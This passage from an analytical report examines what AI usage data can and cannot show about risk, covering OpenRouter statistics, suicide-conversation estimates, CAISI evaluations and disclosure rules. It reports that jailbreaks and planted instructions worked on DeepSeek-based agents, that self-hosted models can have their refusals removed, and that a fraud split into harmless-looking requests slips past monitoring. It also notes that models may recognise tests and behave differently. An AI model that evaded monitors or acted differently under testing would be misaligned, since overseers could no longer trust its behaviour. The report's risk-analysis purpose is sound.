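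OpenRouter's interest is easier to identify because its business depends on customers wanting many models, and its data make it look like a good place to watch the market. Asplund's firm, Sacra, estimates that OpenRouter's annualised revenue reached $140 million in July 2026, after growing 29% a month for four months. Stripe's reported purchase of OpenRouter would add another interested party, since Stripe sells payment services to AI companies. As the new owner, Stripe could also stop publishing the daily counts.

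The clearest overstatement in *State of AI* is its claim that OpenRouter's scale and diversity make it "a representative lens on large-scale LLM usage dynamics." Scale doesn't make a sample representative if its members chose to join, and OpenRouter wasn't large either, with about 5% of the traffic across three channels. The study does include the necessary caveats that its data are observational, that the platform's models and prices shape them, and that some use elsewhere looks different. But those who cite the figures may not repeat these caveats, and OpenRouter lists the Brookings Institution, Reuters and Cisco among those who have cited its data.

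Companies that report on themselves can also choose when to publish. OpenAI gave its API total in an announcement about a record funding round, and Google gives its total in earnings calls. In 2025 Google specified customers' direct use of its own models through the API, while in 2026 it referred to "our model APIs", so the growth between the two dates may include a change in what Google counts.

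In Anthropic's survey, the people who delegate most to Claude are the most optimistic about their jobs, a finding that suits the company. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may delegate more, and reports that controlling for how long people had used Claude made little difference. That check is useful but doesn't rule out enthusiasm as the explanation, since someone can be enthusiastic from the first day. Outsiders can't test other explanations without the linked data.

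Outsiders can check different things at different publishers. They can recalculate token shares from OpenRouter's daily counts, which tests the arithmetic but not the logs behind the counts. Researchers and journalists can also apply to OpenRouter for more data. The task labels are harder to check because the text behind them isn't public. The three outside groups that studied Claude conversations chose their own questions, but Anthropic kept control of the data and the results.

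Publishers usually cite privacy as the reason for withholding data. OpenRouter says that it doesn't sell prompt data and shares only aggregated trends. Privacy is a good reason not to release conversations, which can contain medical details or passwords, but Google or OpenAI could publish monthly tokens by model and by route without revealing what anyone typed. Competitors would, however, learn something about their business. If OpenRouter has 10% of all tokens, the October estimates imply that Google's API has about 18% and OpenAI's about 17%. Knowing what share of the tokens on those two APIs went to Chinese or open-weight models would narrow the range for the overall share from 90 percentage points to 55.

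## What usage data can show about risk

If people mostly ask AI for recipes, essays and computer code, it is tempting to conclude that AI is mostly harmless. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The harm AI causes depends on how much people use it and for what.
2. Usage data measure how much people use it and for what.
3. Dangerous uses would appear in the data.
4. A use that is rare in the data is a small risk.
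5. Past use predicts future use.

The argument works fairly well for common harms from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, but badly for rare and severe harms. Those may never appear in the data, can matter even when very few uses involve them, and can become possible as soon as a more capable model comes out.

### How harm depends on use

Suppose people use AI in several ways, numbered k. Let Nₖ be the number of uses of each kind, hₖ the fraction that lead to harm, and Lₖ the average size of the harm when they do. The expected harm is then

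H = N₁h₁L₁ + N₂h₂L₂ + N₃h₃L₃ + …

Usage data provide estimates of N for channels whose owners publish figures, but rarely of h or L. A company could count every medical question its chatbot receives and still not know how many answers were wrong or how many people acted on them.

Some harm could also come from AI that no customer uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of models that developers run internally, which could profile users or automate research.

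The formula also leaves out harm that AI prevents. Someone who gets a mediocre answer from a chatbot might otherwise have found a worse one on a web forum. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a full analysis would have to subtract such benefits.

### Widely used models and common sensitive uses

Usage counts are most helpful for deciding which models to test for risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that when many applications depend on one model, a fault in it can spread to all of them. Market shares show which models are this widely used. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of November 2026, so a security flaw in it could have affected that share of the platform's traffic. A tester with time for only one model would have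 had good reason to choose it.

Usage data also show which sensitive uses are common. Health was the leading topic for Copilot on phones. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. Most of those people had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. Regulators who looked only at approved medical software would therefore miss most of this use.

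Records of real conversations can also expose failures that tests miss. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting in which models that had scored well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Usage data also shows that people are delegating more to AI. The share of OpenRouter's tokens from keys labeled agentic rose from 8% to 76% in a year. That share doesn't measure how often agents do damage, but it shows companies and regulators that questions about what an agent may do without asking now affect most of the platform's tokens.

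### From usage to harm in conversations about suicide

Mengesha and colleagues have gone further than most in reasoning from usage to harm using only public data. They asked in how many conversations per year Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and received replies that encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

One estimate starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, scales the number up to cover other chatbots, and assumes that about 18% of users are American. This gives 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to the whole period gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

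The team used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in such conversations. The estimates were about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
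| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

By this estimate, the number of bad responses grew while the rate per conversation fell. Both figures matter, because the number alone would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous and the rate alone would leave out the extra 1.6 million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, they give it a weight of 58.6%, compared with 9.8% for a worsening rate with stable or growing use, and assign the rest to "unclassifiable".

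The totals are less reliable than the direction. OpenAI's test results came from conversations it described as challenging, so chatbots probably did better in typical ones, and the estimate of 4 million is probably too high. An undesired response also doesn't mean that someone was injured.

The direction is more reliable because a constant error cancels out. If the true share of users were 0.3% in both years, both totals would double but their ratio would stay the same. But OpenAI published the 0.15% figure only once, so the threefold rise in relevant conversations reflects only the growth in users. It would be wrong if new users brought up suicide more or less often than earlier ones.

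ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so the 0.15% rate implies about 1.3 million people a week. That group would be too small to see on a chart of ChatGPT's main topics.

### How CAISI used OpenRouter's request counts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used its count of 97.5 million OpenRouter requests in its September 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models.

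*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the request count for DeepSeek V3.1 in the four weeks after its release. That count was about 25% higher than the first-month figure for an American open-weight model, which must therefore have had about 78 million requests.

CAISI's findings on risk had little to do with the usage figure, and its security findings came from tests. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. CAISI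 ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so these results did not depend on whether anyone used the models on OpenRouter.

The summary doesn't mention OpenRouter. It supports its finding that adoption of Chinese models had grown with a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads of DeepSeek models since January 2025. The request count was therefore a second piece of evidence for that one finding.

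The 97.5 million requests were reasonable evidence that developers were trying the newer DeepSeek model, but not much more. Some probably came from customers who had moved from an older DeepSeek model. The total was also small. ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so it would reach 97.5 million in about an hour.

Request counts could be more useful for estimating risk if CAISI combined them with its test results. If one in 10,000 of those requests were overtly malicious and used the jailbreak, DeepSeek's model would answer about 9,200 of the resulting 9,750 requests, and a typical American model about 780. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and neither the request count nor the tests show the real share. The share would probably also differ between models, because people with malicious requests have a reason to choose the model that answers them.

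CAISI's later evaluations relied less on adoption figures.

| Model evaluated | Published | Measure of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Downloads and OpenRouter requests |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Downloads |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | None |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK's AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | None |

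In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI concluded that the model had not been widely adopted, because a month after release it had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had a month after its own release. Download counts favour small models, so they are weak evidence about the use of a large one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reported capabilities and costs but no measure of use.

Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) measured adoption in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* by counting visits from 135 countries to the websites of American and Chinese chatbots. Website visits don't include requests sent by software, which make up most of what OpenRouter records, so a country could rank high on one measure and low on the other.

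### What zero cases in a million messages can rule out

Suppose a company draws a million messages at random, checks every one without error, and finds no case of some serious misuse. If a fraction p of all messages involves that misuse, the chance that a random sample of n messages contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 1,000,000 and p = 3 in a million, the chance of seeing no cases is about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance is even lower. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 3 per million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is always close to 3/n.

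At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of 3 per million is 7,500 messages a day. This is an upper limit, and the sample is also consistent with zero.

An imperfect detector raises the limit. If it finds only a fraction s of the cases, the limit becomes 3/(sn).

| Share of cases the detector finds | Upper limit per million messages | Upper limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 7,500 |
| Half | 6 | 15,000 |
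| One in ten | 30 | 75,000 |
| None | No limit | No limit |

Even with a perfect detector, lowering the limit to one message a day would require a random sample of 7.5 billion messages, equal to three full days of traffic. The limit applies only to the period the sample came from. A seven-day sample in May cannot reveal a burst of misuse in June, so Anthropic's change to continuous sampling helps.

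The calculation counts messages rather than people. The 7,500 messages might come from 7,500 people who each tried something once, or from 75 people who each sent 100. The second case would probably worry a safety team more.

A use of AI can be missing from a published report even when it appears in the company's own data, because Clio and the ChatGPT study both leave out small groups to protect privacy. Anthropic's measure of how many jobs Claude touches also treats a task with 14 conversations in a million as absent. At ChatGPT's volume, 14 messages in a million would be 35,000 a day. These rules make sense for research on the economy, but they remove the kind of rare case that a study of severe misuse would need to find. Anthropic's safety staff, who use Clio without these limits, may see cases that readers of its reports can't.

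A company could avoid the sampling problem by screening all of its traffic automatically, but it would have to deal with false alarms. Suppose it receives 2.5 billion messages a day and one in a million, or 2,500, is dangerous. A detector that finds half of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages would raise 1,250 correct alarms and 2.5 million false ones, so only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct. Further checks, such as looking at the account's other conversations, could greatly reduce the number of false alarms.

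### Misuse that leaves no recognisable trace

The calculation assumes that dangerous messages are as likely as others to reach the company's logs. People who want to send such messages have a reason to go elsewhere if they know that the company monitors its service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that adversaries can get around most methods of monitoring the wider use of AI.

An attacker could easily avoid leaving usage data by running an open-weight model on private servers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 this way for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and found that the model never refused to help on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. CAISI also warned that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, for example by altering the model so that it stops refusing.

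Better safeguards can make one company's data look better without reducing misuse overall. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a chatbot, and a new filter drives 600 of them to self-hosted models. The company would record a 60% fall in misuse, but the total would not have changed. In practice, the filter may still be worthwhile, because some people would give up and others would end up with a less capable model, but the company's figures can't show how many did either.

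Usage logs can also contain misuse that doesn't look like misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that users sometimes get harmful help by breaking a request into smaller steps. For example, someone planning a fraud could ask for a polite letter in the style of a bank, a Spanish translation of it, a web form that collects names and account numbers, and an explanation of how bulk email services work. Each request is ordinary office work, and a classifier would correctly label the four as writing, translation, programming and information-seeking.

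A detector that reads one message at a time finds almost none of the cases in which a person splits a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, so finding none puts no useful limit on how many there are. A detector that reads the whole account would do better. But if the person sent each request to a different company, no company would have the whole project in its records.

### Rare uses can carry most of the risk

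Even an accurate count of dangerous uses would not measure the risk, because some harmful uses do far more damage than others. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 million questions about household repairs in a year, and one answer in 100,000 causes $1,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1 million. Suppose 100 other requests that year help with attacks on company networks, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss from those requests is $100 million.

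In an invented example, attack requests are one in a million of all requests but account for 99% of the expected loss. Ranking uses by volume would put them last. If the loss per attack were smaller, that ranking could be right. Usage logs don't show the size of the loss, so that estimate has to come from people who study attacks.

A small share of usage can pose different levels of risk depending on the type of harm. If bad medical advice affects one person at a time, halving its share roughly halves the harm. For an attack that needs to succeed only once, whether any attempt can work matters more than whether there are 100 attempts or 50.

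### When past use is a poor guide

Ordinary uses of chatbots change slowly enough for last year's figures to be helpful. Writing took more than two years to fall from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT messages. A dangerous use can become possible much faster, because the limit is often the model's ability rather than what its users want.

Usage data can quickly fall behind what new models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models could get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released a month later and also intended for open-weight release, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Usage data from June could not have included attacks that used Kimi K3, however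 well the data was collected and classified.

The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so success there doesn't mean the model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

### Misuse reports, incident databases and evaluations

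Misuse reports, incident databases and tests can supply some of what usage data lack, though each has selection problems of its own.

**Misuse reports.** Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse they have found on their services. Investigators start with a suspicious account instead of a random sample, so they can follow one person or group through many conversations. Bengio and colleagues draw on such reports by AI companies to conclude that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of misuse happens, no matter how many other messages are harmless.

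These reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. They cover only what a company detected on its own service and chose to publish, so a company that published nothing might have the most misuse. Detection rates also change. Suppose a company catches 10% of 500 misusers in one year and 30% of 300 in the next. It would report 50 cases and then 90, an 80% rise, even though the number of misusers fell by 40%.

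**Incident databases** collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. Because they start with the harm, they can include cases from any company's product and from self-hosted models. Mengesha and colleagues compared two of them with their own estimates of bad conversations about suicide, which were 2.4 million for 2024 and 4 million for 2025. In the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

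Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury, so the databases did not miss millions of incidents in the usual sense. But three cases are too few to show a trend, and the news covers sudden, dramatic events reported in English better than slow or private harm.

Company disclosures can also distort the counts, because a problem that a company measures but doesn't disclose adds nothing to the total. In a second database, the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the rise came from two entries, one about harmful chatbot characters and the other about OpenAI's statement on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts.

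Deliberate harm is the hardest kind to track with databases. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify either trend, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported.

**Evaluations** test what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Of these sources, only evaluations can reveal a danger before the first real case. But they cover only the dangers that testers thought of, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Evaluations also don't measure how often people use a capability. CAISI found that a model will help to develop exploits, for example, but that finding doesn't show how many people will ask it to.

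Testers are still working out how to measure uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring it.

### What companies must disclose

To connect AI use with harm, someone has to combine data that different organisations hold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes data on how a model is integrated and used, how each application is used, and what impacts and incidents occur. If a hospital buys an app that answers patients' questions, the model's developer can count the requests, the app's maker can see which questions patients ask, and the hospital may find out that an answer harmed someone. None of them alone can calculate the rate of harm per question.

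The European Union has gone furthest in requiring such information. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies that provide or use high-risk systems must report them to national authorities. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the Act, also calls for them to collect and analyse data on their models after release (Measure 3.5).

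Mengesha and colleagues criticise these rules on two grounds. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyse the data, so two companies could both comply and still produce figures that can't be compared. The incident reports also go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. Calculating a rate of harm also requires the number of uses, so a regulator with only the incident reports could not tell whether a model had more incidents because it was more dangerous or because people used it more.

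The code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs it. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list of signatories in Bengio and colleagues' report includes none of the Chinese developers whose models now lead OpenRouter's rankings.

American state laws are narrower. California's law covers a handful of frontier developers. They must report only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and they don't have to tell the public. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents specifically. The 4 million conversations in their estimate would presumably not count as incidents under these state laws.

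Bengio and colleagues write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outside researchers have limited access to real conversations, which makes it hard to study how chatbots affect people. They also conclude that a lack of monitoring and incident reporting makes it hard to judge whether safeguards work. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't ask companies to disclose anything.

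*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system in which developers and the businesses that use their models can report harmful events, as medicine and transport already have. Reports from users would matter most for harms that happen offline, which the developer can't observe. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should help connect the separate sources of monitoring data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) surveys companies' monitoring policies, finds a lack of robust monitoring procedures and standard reporting forms, and proposes guidelines and a template.

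### What companies do disclose

Companies publish most of their usage reports voluntarily and design them to answer questions about work, growth and popularity. Reports on tasks rarely include a count of dangerous requests, the number of messages checked for them, or the share of those requests that the detector would have missed. A reader needs all three to calculate even the upper limits above.

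OpenAI's 0.15% figure is a useful exception because it gives a rate for a specific sensitive use. But Mengesha and colleagues had to work from results that OpenAI gave partly as graphs and relative changes, and that excluded models older than GPT-4o. As of May 2026, Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, so the team had to assume that Gemini's users resembled ChatGPT's.

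At least 20 developers have also published reports on their safety practices under a voluntary framework set up by the G7 countries, but Bengio and colleagues found that the reports vary substantially. These reports describe how a company manages risk rather than how often its models cause harm.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. Usage figures would help competitors, and details of a detector could help people evade it. Bengio and colleagues accept similar reasons for secrecy about training data, including competition and security, but warn that secrecy can also hide bad practices. The same is true of usage data, since an outsider can't tell a company with little misuse from one that has found a lot and not published it.

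A regulator could answer much of this objection by receiving the figures in confidence, or by publishing them after a delay. Competitors would learn much less from a count of serious cases, with the number of messages checked and a tested error rate, than from a breakdown of customers by industry.

Investigating rare, deliberate misuse raises stronger privacy objections than publishing totals does, because staff may have to read conversations, keep them for longer, and link them to an account. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists balancing traceability and privacy as an unsolved problem, including how far regulators should be able to trace a harmful output back to the model that generated it.

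To catch a fraud that someone had split between four AI companies, the companies would have to compare what identifiable customers had asked. Almost everyone in that shared record would have done nothing wrong, and some of their conversations would be about their health, marriages or employers.
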